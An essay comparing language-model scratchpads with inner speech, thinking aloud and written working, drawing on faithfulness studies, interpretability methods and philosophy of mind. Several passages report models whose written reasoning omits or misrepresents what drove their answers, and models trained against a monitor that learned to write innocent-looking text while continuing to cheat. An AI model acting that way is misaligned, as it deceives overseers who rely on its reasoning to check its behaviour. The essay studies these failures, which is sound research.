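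That conclusion seems right for this model, which Kshirsagar trained only once, but it is harder to extend to latent reasoning in general because the model never learned to play well. It found the best move, as judged by a strong chess program, in 9% or 10% of positions, about as often as random legal moves would. A model with no useful analysis of a position has nothing useful to store in a latent thought. This model could also reconsider the board in the sections it still wrote in words.

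Before reinforcement learning, noise changed which move the model chose in 18% of positions, though it didn't change how many of the model's moves were legal. So the thoughts had some effect on what the model played, but not a helpful one.

The developers of Switch, a similar system for mathematics, ran nearly the same test and drew the opposite conclusion. Noise lowered accuracy by 9.5 percentage points, skipping the latent steps lowered it by 19, and zeros lowered it from 100% to 33.3%. They tested only problems the model had already solved using its latent thoughts, so disturbing the thoughts could only lower accuracy, which makes them look more important. Kshirsagar lists further studies on each side, including one that found compressed information about the reasoning steps in the latent thoughts of larger models. Whether latent thoughts work as a scratchpad may well depend on how developers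 train the model and what they train it to do.

### Whether the text describes what happened

Researchers usually test faithfulness by adding something to the question that will influence the answer, then checking whether the scratchpad mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the correct option was always in the same place, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B on new questions, even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by up to 36%. Their scratchpads contained detailed arguments for B and never mentioned the pattern.

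Chen and colleagues (2025) used a more obvious hint, an answer placed in the prompt. The models usually gave that answer, often when they would have chosen a different one without the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%.

Barez and colleagues also cite a study by Chua and Evans in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacked the same training in reasoning. That training seems to make a model more likely to mention hints. But DeepSeek-R1 mentioned them 39% of the time in another study, so these percentages depend on the hints and can't serve as a general score for a model's honesty.

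Both models Chen and colleagues tested came out in early 2025, and newer models might do better or worse. Barez and colleagues doubt that progress alone will solve the problem, since a more capable model may simply write more convincing explanations. Training can also make written reasoning more misleading. When Baker and colleagues rewarded models for scratchpads that a monitor approved of, the models learned to write innocent-looking text while continuing to cheat.

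A scratchpad can also reverse cause and effect. Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation in which a cosine came to 0.8, which made the answer 4. The researchers traced the computation inside the model and found that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing 0.8 because that would lead to 4.

Other mistakes are visible in the text. A model may write that the long side of a triangle is 16, when it should be 13, and then use 13 in the next line without mentioning the correction. Following the written steps would give the wrong perimeter, so the right one must have come from something the model didn't write.

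Lindsey and colleagues also studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Part of the computation worked like a lookup table, with an entry for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and other parts calculated the sum. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding the digits in columns and carrying the one, as children learn to do at school.

Barez and colleagues count a model's incorrect description of its own arithmetic as a failure of chain of thought. But the model gave this description after it had answered, so the case is closer to the shoppers who invented reasons for choosing a pair of stockings than to someone muttering through a calculation. It doesn't show that the model would have written misleading steps if it had needed steps to find the answer.

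### Incomplete or false

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests wrongly count an incomplete description as a false one. A model computes many things at once, but a scratchpad is a single sequence of sentences, so it has to leave things out. An unmentioned hint may be one of these omissions.

Zaman and Srivastava gave three small models multiple-choice questions with one of three hints: a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, a label in the formatting of the question, or black squares beside an answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, at least 80% of the scratchpads didn't mention it. They then ran two other tests on these scratchpads.

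In one study, researchers replaced the whole scratchpad with three dots. The model's answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many of the experiments, and in 60% of cases in one of them. In the other study, researchers adjusted the model's weights to make it forget one reasoning step at a time, then had it answer without a scratchpad. For one of the models, at least half of the scratchpads they could test contained a step that affected the answer.

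Zaman and Srivastava call the scratchpads that passed either test faithful, but the test with dots measures only whether the model's answer depends on the scratchpad. A boy who has invented his working may rely on it when he reads out his answer, even though it isn't a true account of where the answer came from. The test of forgetting comes closer to measuring whether the scratchpad describes the model's reasoning, because it checks whether the model uses the information in a step even when it hasn't written that step down.

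They also asked each model the same question up to 128 times, to see whether the hint would turn up eventually. If *n* answers follow the hint and *c* of their scratchpads mention it, the chance that a random selection of *k* scratchpads includes at least one mention is:

1 − (ways to choose *k* from the *n* − *c* that don't mention it) ÷ (ways to choose *k* from all *n*)

One model reached nearly 90% for the professor's opinion with 16 scratchpads, while the other two stayed below 50%. Extra attempts made little difference for the formatting label and the black squares. Zaman and Srivastava take the first result as a sign that the models left the professor out for brevity. They suggest that models treat a person's advice as more worth mentioning than a mark on the page.

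A figure of 90% can occur even when most scratchpads leave out the hint. Suppose that all 128 answers follow the hint and only 17 scratchpads (13%) mention it. The formula then gives a 91% chance that at least one of 16 selected scratchpads mentions it. The test shows that a model can mention the hint, but someone who relies on a model normally reads only one scratchpad, which will probably leave it out.

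Their best argument comes from separating two ways a hint can affect an answer. It can do so directly, or by changing what the model writes, which then affects the answer. Zaman and Srivastava found that some of the hint's influence came through what the model wrote, even when the scratchpad never mentioned the hint. For instance, a model that has read the professor's opinion might write down more points in favour of that answer and choose it because of them. These would be its real reasons, but a reader wouldn't know why it had thought of them and not of others.

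Failing a hint test doesn't show that a model's whole scratchpad is unfaithful. Barez and colleagues accept this, and agree that a faithful scratchpad needn't describe every computation. But they argue that even modest unfaithfulness is dangerous if a doctor or a court is relying on the explanation. They also reject the excuse that people rationalise too, because investigators can often check a person's story against documents, and researchers can inspect the inside of a model in a way that nobody may inspect a person's mind.

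### Looking for silent words inside a model

If the scratchpad leaves so much out, something else in the model might be a better match for silent speech. Mann and Gregory had to look for it by questioning a chatbot, because OpenAI hadn't made the software fully public. Their conversation is mostly of historical interest now, but it shows why questioning a model isn't enough. The chatbot wrote that it had inner speech, and that the last thing it had said to itself was "What is the best way to solve this problem?" It also wrote that "shorten" and "lorten" don't rhyme because the vowel sound is "o" in one and "o" in the other. A program that continues text in a likely way could produce both statements without having inner speech.

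In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) could examine the models' hidden states because they were studying Claude models at Anthropic. They searched these states for words that a model was ready to produce but hadn't necessarily produced.

Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts with a hidden state in one of the model's middle layers. The researchers calculate how a tiny change in it would affect the model's final layer, both at that point in the text and later on. They average the result over 1,000 texts, which removes effects that occur only in one particular context. This gives a table of numbers, *J*, for each layer. To read a hidden state *h*, they use nearly the same formula that turns the last hidden state into probabilities for the next token:

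words the model is ready to say = softmax(*hJW*)

Here *J* stands in for all the layers the computation hasn't reached yet. The result ranks every token in the vocabulary, and usually only a couple of dozen matter at any moment. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of the hidden states that such a short list can capture. It accounts for no more than a tenth of the variation in those states.

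When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, "Soccer" appeared in the J-space before the model gave that answer. This isn't surprising, since they built the lens to find words the model might say. The more interesting cases are words the model uses without writing them. Given the phrase "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answered 8, and "spider" appeared in its middle layers. When the researchers replaced only the "spider" part of the hidden state with "ant", the model answered 6.

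The researchers repeated the swap on 50 questions with a hidden middle step. It produced the expected new answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The model seems to have settled on the animal before the number, since swapping the animals worked only in earlier layers than swapping the numbers did. This is evidence against another explanation they considered, that the "spider" pattern contained a bit of "8" and the swap changed the answer directly.

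Other experiments found something more like human silent speech. When researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, it wrote out the sentence while "nine" and then "seven" appeared in the J-space. When they told it to ignore something, the word appeared there less often than when they told it to think about it, but more often than when nobody had mentioned it. People have the same trouble when they try not to think of a white bear. Before the model wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, its J-space already contained the rhyme "fight". When the researchers replaced it with "light", the ending changed from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the planned word had affected the word before it.

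Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps, and 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the J-space in successively later layers. A scratchpad that gave those numbers would describe the computation fairly well, but the answer wouldn't depend on it. As models manage more steps silently, fewer tasks will require them to write their steps down.

### What the J-space does and doesn't do

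Models seem not to need the J-space for most of what they do. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its hidden states. The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" was in the J-space in each case, but the model used it only for some tasks.

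Anthropic reports that when researchers suppressed the whole J-space, Claude could still hold a normal conversation and recall simple facts but lost its "higher-order cognitive functions". This roughly parallels the earlier experiments in which people could do many things, but not everything, while repeating irrelevant words. However, Anthropic is describing its own product, and "higher-order" covers whichever tasks the suppression impaired.

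The description of the J-space as a "global workspace" comes from a theory in which global broadcast makes information conscious. To test for similar broadcast, Gurnee and colleagues swapped "France" for another country in questions about its capital, language and continent, and did the same with months, animals and numbers. The model gave the answer that fitted the new word in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swaps worked badly for numbers, either because the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or because the lens isn't good at finding them.

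Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that Claude has everything global workspace theory attributes to the brain. In the theory, specialised systems compete for access to the workspace and information flows back to them, whereas the broadcast the researchers found in Claude happens in a single pass through the layers. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, who helped develop the theory, discussed the work with Anthropic before it came out. In the abstract of their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache describe the J-space as reportable and note that Anthropic's report changed partly in response to their questions.

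In some ways the J-space is closer to silent speech than a scratchpad is. Its contents don't appear in the output, the model can often report them when asked, and it can keep them active while it writes about something else. The comparison is weaker when it comes to what is being said, because the lens gives a list of words rather than a sentence. Chalmers makes the general point in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system, it may be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even a whole sentence wouldn't show whether the system believed it, wanted it or was only supposing it.

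The J-space may contain only labels for the things a model is working on, with the relations between them stored elsewhere. Condensed inner speech also leaves things out, but the speaker can usually supply them. These labels would still be useful for reasoning, but having them would be more like having several words on the tip of one's tongue than like telling oneself something.

It isn't clear that the model is using words. The lens can describe a hidden state only by ranking tokens, so its results always look like words, and it misses concepts that take more than one token to write. When researchers asked the model in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. Replacing the English words with "long" and "longer" made the model answer with the Chinese word for "long". The model may have been thinking in English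 and translating, or it may have had a concept that belonged to no particular language, with "big" as the closest available token.

### Translating hidden states into sentences

A method that produced whole sentences would seem to solve part of this problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, also at Anthropic, developed one in 2026 called a natural language autoencoder. It uses two altered copies of the model. The first receives a hidden state and writes a short description of it in English. The second reads only the description and tries to rebuild the original hidden state. Training rewards the pair for making the squared distance between the original, *h*, and the rebuilt version, *ĥ*, as small as possible:

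error = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

In Claude models up to Opus 4.6, the rebuilt states captured about 60–80% of the variation in the originals. The descriptions read like reports of what the model was thinking, and Anthropic announced the method as a way to turn Claude's thoughts into text.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this kind of success doesn't make the descriptions true. To rebuild a hidden state, the second copy only needs enough information to tell which state it was. Suppose the description is that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. Those words might be enough to rebuild the state, in which case the score would be just as good if the claim about softening bad news were false or missing.

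Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They thought the model reached "Austin" through a hidden state for Texas. When they replaced that hidden state with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If they had been wrong about what the hidden state did, the swap would probably have failed. Rebuilding a hidden state from a description doesn't test the description in this way. So the swap of "spider" for "ant" is better evidence of what a hidden state does than a fluent sentence about spiders would be.

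The autoencoder's developers ran some tests of this kind. In one, a description produced just before the model wrote a line of verse mentioned a plan to end on "rabbit". They changed the word to "mouse", reconstructed a hidden state from each version of the description, and used the difference between the two to alter the model's hidden state. About half the time, the model then ended the line on "mouse". Šekrst and Geld accept that the word had identified a state that affected what the model wrote, but point out that it took a separate experiment to show this.

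The developers also removed individual claims about the input text from the descriptions and measured how much worse the rebuilding became. Removing true claims harmed the rebuilding more than removing false ones, which suggests that training should favour true claims. But removing a false claim that was close to the subject also did more harm than removing an unrelated one, and the rate of invented details didn't fall during training. The developers therefore recommend looking for recurring themes and checking them by other means.

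That advice is hardest to follow where the method would be most useful. The descriptions sometimes suggest that a model believes it is being tested, although its visible text doesn't mention this. Making the prompts more realistic changes how often the descriptions suggest this, so the hidden state responds to something about the situation. But it would respond the same way if it only registered that the prompts looked artificial and the model had no belief about being tested.

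## Inner speech, thinking aloud, written working or none of them

A schoolgirl multiplying 47 by 36 on paper writes 36 under 47 and starts with the 6. Six sevens are 42, so she writes 2 and puts a small 4 above the next column. Six fours are 24, and the carried 4 makes 28, so her first row is 282. The 3 in 36 stands for 30, so she begins the second row with a 0 at the right-hand end. Three sevens are 21, so she writes 1 and carries 2. Three fours are 12, and the carried 2 makes 14, so the second row is 1410. She adds the rows and gets 1692.

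None of these steps is harder than six times seven, and she writes down the results so she doesn't have to remember them. If a scratchpad helps a model in the same way, written working may be a better comparison for it than inner speech or thinking aloud.

### Working on paper

In 1986, David Rumelhart, Paul Smolensky, James McClelland and Geoffrey Hinton used long multiplication to explain how people reason logically. They thought the brain works mostly by settling on whatever interpretation best fits its input, as when someone recognises a face. This makes people good at seeing answers, but few can look at 343 × 822 and see the product. Instead, people can learn to see the first step, which is to write a 6 under the 3 and the 2. With the 6 written down, they can look at the page again and see what to do next.

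On this account, a person does long multiplication by repeatedly looking at marks, doing an easy step and making another mark. With practice, she can do short problems without paper by imagining the marks. Rumelhart and his colleagues thought people often do logic this way too. To see what follows from "All A are B" and "No C are B", someone can draw or picture a circle for A inside a circle for B, with a circle for C outside both. They also thought that inventing a notation that makes a problem easy might be the highest human intellectual ability, and that most people get their notations from their culture.

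A language model learns its notations from people's writing, and the loop that produces a scratchpad resembles the way a person works on paper. Asked for 47 × 36, a model might write that 47 × 30 is 1410, that 47 × 6 is 282 and that the total is 1692. Each of these steps is easier than the original multiplication.

Rumelhart and his colleagues described something even more like a scratchpad, but they called it internal speech. They imagined a network that produces a sentence, takes it back as input and responds to it as it would to somebody else's. The network's state is richer than any sentence, so the words pick out part of it, and that part then has more influence on what the network does next. They suspected that it makes little difference whether people tell themselves what to do or write it down, since either way people then follow an instruction. Buckner mentions the nursery rhymes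 that teach children to tie their shoes, which a child can follow whether she or her father recites them.

The cycle alone doesn't show whether a scratchpad is more like paper or inner speech. The details of the sum are more helpful, and some of them count against the comparison with paper.

The girl's page has two dimensions. Digits that belong together are in the same column, so she can find what to add by looking down it. The model's scratchpad is a single line of tokens, so it has to work out which digit of 282 goes with which digit of 1410.

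She also writes each row from right to left, so she knows what to carry before she needs it. A model normally writes a number from left to right, starting with the digit that can depend on all the others. This doesn't matter in 1410 + 282, where nothing carries. But 1410 + 592 is 2002, and the first digit is 2 only because of a carry that started in the tens column. The model has to work this out before it writes the total, either silently or by going through the columns one at a time. Nayoung Lee and colleagues found in 2023 that small models learned addition much more easily when they wrote the answer backwards.

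Finally, the girl can cross out the small 4 once she has used it, so that she doesn't add it to the second row. A model can write that it has finished with the 4, but the 4 stays in the text.

### Whether the paper is part of the thinking

The page helps the girl multiply, but some philosophers go further and say that what happens on the page is part of her thinking. Andy Clark and David Chalmers made the best-known argument for this in 1998. One of their examples was the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio had estimated that players take about a second to turn a shape 90 degrees in their heads, but only about 0.3 seconds to turn it on the screen, including the time to choose the button. Players often turn a shape on the screen to find out whether it will fit. Clark and Chalmers argued that if turning the shape in the head is thinking,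 then turning it on the screen to answer the same question is thinking too.

Their other example concerns belief. Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything important in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum's address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers think that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, just as Inga did before she remembered. They also imagine a twin whose brain and body are exactly like Otto's, but who once wrote "51st Street" by mistake. The twin will walk to the wrong street, so they think he has a different belief, even though the only difference is in the notebook.

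Otto's notebook can contain his beliefs only because he always has it with him, can find things in it easily and trusts what he finds, so a library book that he could consult if he took the trouble would not qualify.

Richard Menary's 2007 paper on writing as thinking relies less on the similarity between paper and memory. Menary argues that writing and rearranging sentences is itself part of thinking, because it lets people do things the brain can't do alone. For example, an essayist may notice a contradiction only when two of her claims are next to each other on the page, and resolve it by moving one and rewriting the other.

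Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that something can help a person think without being part of her mind. They mock the opposite view by asking why the pencil thought that two and two were four, and answering that it was coupled to a mathematician. Clark replies that nobody supposes the pencil thinks, but that it could still be part of something that does, just as a single neuron is.

This reply shows that an unthinking object could be part of a thinker, but not that the pencil is. Robert Rupert argues that notebooks work too differently from human memory to count as the same kind of thing. For instance, people remember words better if they came up with the words themselves, and old associations can make new ones harder to learn. Neither effect applies to a notebook. Rupert thinks psychologists can explain Otto's behaviour by saying that his mind relies heavily on his notebook.

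This argument is harder to apply to a model, which has no skull to mark where its mind would end. If "the model" means the weights and the calculations they specify, the model reads the scratchpad from outside, but if it means the whole running program, the scratchpad is inside, along with the stored results from earlier positions in the text. People can choose whichever definition suits their purpose, so the scratchpad's being "inside" or "outside" is weak evidence of whether it is a thought.

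A more useful objection from Adams and Aizawa is that genuine thoughts have meaning in their own right, whereas "53rd Street" in a notebook means something only because people use the words that way. The words in a scratchpad also got their meanings from people. So on this view the scratchpad could be part of a model's thinking only if something else in the system had meaning of its own, and probably not even then.

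### Voicing a thought and explaining it

The girl could also do her sum aloud, muttering "six sevens, forty-two, carry four". Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, two pioneers of the think-aloud method, wanted to know when talking would change a person's thinking. If she is already saying "carry four" silently, she only has to add the sound. If she is picturing an abacus, she has to put the picture into words. This takes longer, but they thought it doesn't change the order of her thoughts. If somebody asks her to explain why she is carrying the four, she has to think of reasons she may not have been considering, and this can change what she does next. Ericsson and Simon therefore told people to talk as if they were alone, and only reminded them to keep talking if they fell silent.

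In 2011, Fox, Ericsson and Best combined 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants to compare thinking aloud with describing or explaining what one is doing. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on how well people did compared with working silently (the correlation was −0.03, indistinguishable from zero). People who had to describe or explain what they were doing did better than those who worked silently. All forms of talking tended to slow people down.

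Thinking aloud could harm performance on some tasks even if its average effect is zero. In 1993, Jonathan Schooler and colleagues found that people who talked while they worked solved fewer insight problems, the kind whose answers tend to come suddenly, though some later experiments found no such effect. There is good evidence that explaining material helps people learn it. Michelene Chi and colleagues asked schoolchildren to explain each sentence of a passage about blood circulation as they read it, and these children learned more than others who read the passage twice.

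In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers compares scratchpads with thinking aloud, partly because he is looking for what he calls a thought log, a running record of what an AI system believes, wants and supposes. Most methods of looking inside a model produce numbers or isolated concepts that researchers have to interpret, whereas a scratchpad already consists of sentences. People who think aloud often reveal something about their reasoning, so scratchpads might too. But Chalmers expects even accurate scratchpads to leave out important attitudes. And if a system doesn't normally use a scratchpad, one that researchers get it to write will play no part in how it usually works.

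Chalmers's comparison also depends on spoken steps feeding back into the reasoning. The results of Fox and colleagues don't necessarily count against this, because the people who worked silently could still talk to themselves. Speaking the steps may make no difference to people, while writing them makes a large difference to many models, but the studies only compared speaking aloud with silence. The equivalent test for a model would compare written steps with steps it can take in its hidden states. On easy problems, the scratchpad might then make as little difference as thinking aloud does.

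Prompts that ask a model to explain its reasoning step by step are more like the instructions that Ericsson and Simon warned against. People tend to do better when asked to explain themselves, and so do many models, but in both cases the request may change the reasoning. This matters less to a user who only wants the right answer than to a researcher who wants to know how the model would have reached it without the request.

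Ericsson and Simon were also careful about what they inferred from people's reports. If the girl says "forty-two", a psychologist can infer that she probably had 42 in mind at that moment, and can check this against how long she took and what mistakes she made. The psychologist doesn't have to accept her theory of how she multiplies. Researchers can likewise use a scratchpad as evidence, combined with other evidence.

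Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought and had GPT-4o classify how each paper used them. It classified 21.7% as relying on the text to explain how the model works or to argue that a system is safe, as did 14 of the 35 papers about medical AI. These figures are estimates because they depend on GPT-4o's judgement of selected passages. Šekrst and Geld describe the mistake as treating text that training has attached to a process as if it were a report on that process. A child's muttering while she works is different, because nobody has trained her to say things that go well with correct answers.

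### The case for none of them

Written working, inner speech and thinking aloud all help people reason because of what the words or figures mean. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that there is no good reason to assume scratchpads help models in the same way. They prefer to call the text "intermediate tokens", and think words like "reasoning" and "thinking" encourage people to trust answers that they should check. They accept that the tokens improve a model's answers. They also accept that some passages may make sense to a reader, but claim that readers can't rely on this, because a model trained on human writing will produce text that sounds like human working whether or not it uses the text as people would.

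The main evidence comes from an experiment with mazes. It is hard to check whether pages of ordinary prose are correct reasoning, so Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small models on the records of a search program called A\*. The program looks for a path through a grid of 30 × 30 squares. At each stage, it explores the square with the lowest score:

score = steps taken from the start + distance left to the goal

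The distance left is the number of rows plus the number of columns between the square and the goal, ignoring walls. If a square is five steps from the start, and the goal is three columns and two rows away, the square's score is 10. The program records each square it adds to its options and each one it finishes with. Every line of the record has an exact meaning, so another program can check whether a model's record contains an illegal move, such as walking through a wall.

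After training on 500,000 mazes, each with a correct search record and path, a model solved 79.9% of new mazes of the same type. A model trained on the paths alone solved 10.0%. A third model, trained on the right path for each maze but the search record from a different one, solved 83.3%, although none of the records it wrote were valid. The records therefore seem to help even when they don't serve as written working. On cave-like mazes unlike any in its training, the third model solved 11.7%, while the model trained on correct records solved none.

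Training on a mixture of correct and swapped records produced worse results than training mainly on either. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the records need to follow a consistent pattern but don't need to be correct.

They also applied reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct paths. In one model trained on correct records, accuracy on mazes of the familiar type rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the validity of its records fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Training that rewards only the answer can therefore make a model more accurate while making its written working less trustworthy.

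The experiment shows that a model can benefit from learning to write steps that have nothing to do with its problem. If the girl got better at multiplying by copying out a stranger's sums, nobody would call the page her working. It is less clear that the meaning of the records makes no difference to models trained on correct ones. The researchers trained two such models, each on a different type of maze. On the type it was trained on, 97.7% of one model's correct paths came with an entirely valid record, and 81.1% of the other's did. Valmeekam and colleagues object that both figures should be 100% if validity reliably went with success, which is a very strict standard. Their results are more persuasive on mazes that needed longer searches than any in training, where only about half of the correct paths came with valid records.

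The records might also have helped mainly during training, as Kshirsagar concluded about latent thoughts in the chess model. Comparing models trained with and without records can't show whether a trained model still uses the record when it solves a maze.

Another objection is that these models were trained only on mazes, whereas an ordinary language model is trained on a vast amount of text in which the steps do bear on the answer. Valmeekam and colleagues partly answer this objection, since they got broadly similar results when they gave the same training to Qwen3 8B, which had already learned from ordinary text. Kambhampati and colleagues also describe question-answering experiments in which models trained on incorrect steps did better than models trained on correct ones. But training a model on irrelevant steps may teach it to ignore steps, so these results don't show that models without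 such training ignore them.

Changing a step is a more direct test. Suppose a model is multiplying 47 by 36, and after it writes that 47 × 6 is 282, a researcher changes the number to 292. If the model answers 1702, it has used the written number, much as Otto's twin acts on the wrong address. A row of dots couldn't have led it to that answer. If it answers 1692, it either got the right total some other way or noticed the mistake. So "none of them" may be right for the model with swapped records but wrong for a model that passes this test, and the same model might pass on long sums and fail on short ones.

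Kambhampati and colleagues say no theory connects the meaning of the tokens with the solution, beyond the fact that any tokens change the probabilities of later ones. Prystawski, Li and Goodman's explanation of why small steps help is at least a start on such a theory, because it depends on which step the model writes, though it may not cover what reinforcement learning adds.

Kambhampati and colleagues also criticise DeepSeek for emphasising an "aha moment", when R1 wrote as if it had suddenly understood something. When a person says "aha", something has usually just changed in her mind. They argue that a model has no such state to change, since writing "aha" only adds one more token to its text. That is a good reason not to treat the word as proof of insight. But something in the hidden states must have made "aha" likely at that point. It may have been the detection of a mistake or just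 a tendency to write "aha" after a long calculation, and researchers would have to look inside the model to find out.

The length of a scratchpad is also poor evidence of effort. Andrea de Varda and colleagues reported in 2025 that the number of tokens models write is related to how long people take over the same problems, which fits the idea that harder problems need more thought. But a model trained on complicated mazes failed on grids with no walls around the start and goal, where the path is obvious, often after writing extremely long records. The relation may hold only for problems like those in training. Kambhampati and colleagues add that the kind of reinforcement learning used for R1 spreads the reward evenly over all tokens, which they think encourages longer text even if it doesn't help.

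They suggest thinking of a scratchpad as an addition to the prompt that the model has learned to write for itself. It needs to satisfy only this condition:

*P*(model solves the task, given the task and the added text) > *P*(model solves the task, given the task alone)

The condition doesn't require the text to make sense. Strings of gibberish can get models to ignore their safety training, so text can influence a model without meaning anything to people. But correct working also meets the condition. The suggestion describes what training rewards but leaves open how the text affects the model, which is where working on paper, speech and gibberish differ.

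Their practical warning doesn't depend on the answer to that question. In a study by some of the same researchers, people who couldn't check an answer themselves were more likely to accept a wrong one if they saw the model's scratchpad or a summary of it. In another, DeepSeek-R1's long scratchpads were the most useful for training smaller models, but people rated them the hardest to interpret.

### How the candidates compare

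Inner speech, thinking aloud and written working differ in several ways that matter for the comparison. The last column describes the raw text a model writes, not the summary a company may display.

| Feature | Inner speech | Thinking aloud | Written working | Scratchpad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Seconds, unless the person repeats it | Seconds, unless someone records it | As long as the paper | Until the program removes it from the model's input |
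| Privacy | Private, apart from limited decoding with electrodes | Anyone nearby can hear it | Anyone can read the page | Anyone with access to the raw text, often only the developer |
| Completeness of rereading | Only what the person remembers | Only what the person remembers | All of it, a little at a time | All of it at every step, though the model may miss things |
| Ability to erase | None, but it fades | None, but it fades | Easy | None in the ordinary loop |
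| Intended audience | Oneself | Oneself, though often at a researcher's request | Oneself, or a teacher | Nobody in particular, unless developers train for readers |
| Condensation | Often heavy | Moderate | Heavy, but in a notation others know | Depends on instructions and training |
| Medium | Words, usually with some sense of sound | Spoken words | Words, figures and diagrams laid out in space | Tokens in a single sequence |
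| Working without it | Often possible | Usually possible, by thinking silently | Possible on short problems | Possible on problems the model can do in its hidden states |

Written working is the best comparison for explaining how a model gets through a long calculation. The text in the scratchpad remains available without rehearsal, the model can return to any part of it, and both the girl and the model can do without it on short problems but not on long ones. The comparison also gives us good reason to expect that a misread or miscopied figure will spoil the result. It fits layout and erasing less well, and it makes rereading sound more reliable than it is. Nelson Liu and colleagues found in 2023 that models of the time often missed information in the middle of a long text, though they could find it at the beginning or end.

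Thinking aloud is a more useful comparison for anyone who reads scratchpads to find out what a model is doing. Researchers who use that method have long dealt with the same problems, such as gaps in what people say and the effect of asking them to explain. They also have good habits, such as checking the words against behaviour. Written working is less helpful here because people often write it for somebody else.

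Inner speech is the item in the table least like a scratchpad. It is private, fades quickly and usually has some sense of sound. The comparison is still useful for asking whether words can direct a system's attention or express what it has concluded, because those questions don't depend on whether the words are written down. But as a medium, inner speech is more like the words in a model's J-space than like the scratchpad.

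Developers could change several entries in the last column without changing the basic loop. They decide who sees the text. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS, for example, has separate channels for analysis, commentary and the final answer, and only the commentary and the answer are meant for users. Developers can also affect condensation and audience by rewarding short or readable text. Persistence and erasing depend on the surrounding program. If the program replaces old text with a summary, the model loses access to the original. If the program lets the model edit a file, the model can cross out a carried 4 in that file.

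A model's intermediate steps can also take forms other than written working. Coconut replaces written tokens with hidden states, which removes most of the likeness to speech or writing. A model that can run programs may write a command to multiply 47 by 36 and read back 1692. Kambhampati and colleagues exclude such commands from their argument, because the program that receives a command must be able to interpret it. Seeing the command and its result gives a user better grounds for trusting the answer than two lines of written working would. But the model has then used the program as a calculator, so the steps of the multiplication no longer appear in its text.

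## What would make verbal reasoning a person's own inference

Suppose a user tells a language model that today is Monday, the August bank holiday, and asks whether she can return a library book. In its scratchpad, the model writes that the library opens on weekdays and that today is Monday, so the library is open. Then it writes, "Wait, it's a bank holiday, so I can't assume that." Its answer advises her to check before she goes.

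A woman with the same question might silently say the same words to herself, and most people would say that she had drawn a conclusion and then changed her mind. A similarity between the scratchpad and her inner speech would show that the model had drawn a conclusion too only if her inner speech was itself part of drawing hers. If people make inferences in some other way and only report them in silent words, a scratchpad could work exactly like inner speech and still contain no inference.

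The sentences do form an argument. In *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility* (2019), the philosopher Paul Boghossian distinguishes an argument, which is a set of propositions, from an inference, which is a psychological step from one belief to another. A logic textbook contains arguments even when nobody is reading it. An inference can also be bad, so the woman may have inferred that the library was open even though she was right to withdraw that conclusion.

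### When a silent sentence is a conclusion

Keith Frankish thinks that a silent sentence can be a commitment. His example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is someone who silently says "I will go to the gym today". She does more than report a decision, because she now has a kind of obligation to herself to go. He sees inner speech as conversation turned inwards, and people who say such things to others normally take on obligations.

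A person can commit herself to a view in the same way. On this account, "so the library is open" is the woman's conclusion if she commits to reasoning and acting as though it were true, for example by putting the book in her bag. She gives up the commitment when she remembers the bank holiday, but she did make it, even if it lasted only two seconds.

It is odd, though, to have an obligation that one can cancel at any time. A promise to a friend binds partly because only the friend can release one from it. This is more of a problem for a decision to go to the gym than for a belief that the library is open. Someone who doesn't feel like going to the gym can change her mind, but she can't decide that the library is shut because she doesn't feel like walking there. She needs a reason to think it is shut, such as the bank holiday.

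Wade Munroe thinks the answer depends on how confident the person is. On his view, a silent sentence represents a sound, a meaning and how likely the sentence is to be true. If the sentence comes with what psychologists call a feeling of rightness, the system that monitors the person's thinking allows it to function as a judgement, which includes ending the inquiry and leading to action.

We can then understand what the woman said in two ways. She may have been sure that the library was open and then remembered the bank holiday, in which case she made a judgement and gave it up. Or the sentence may have felt slightly wrong as she said it, and that feeling made her look for the problem. In that case, she never judged that the library was open. The words are the same either way, so a transcript of her inner speech wouldn't show which happened.

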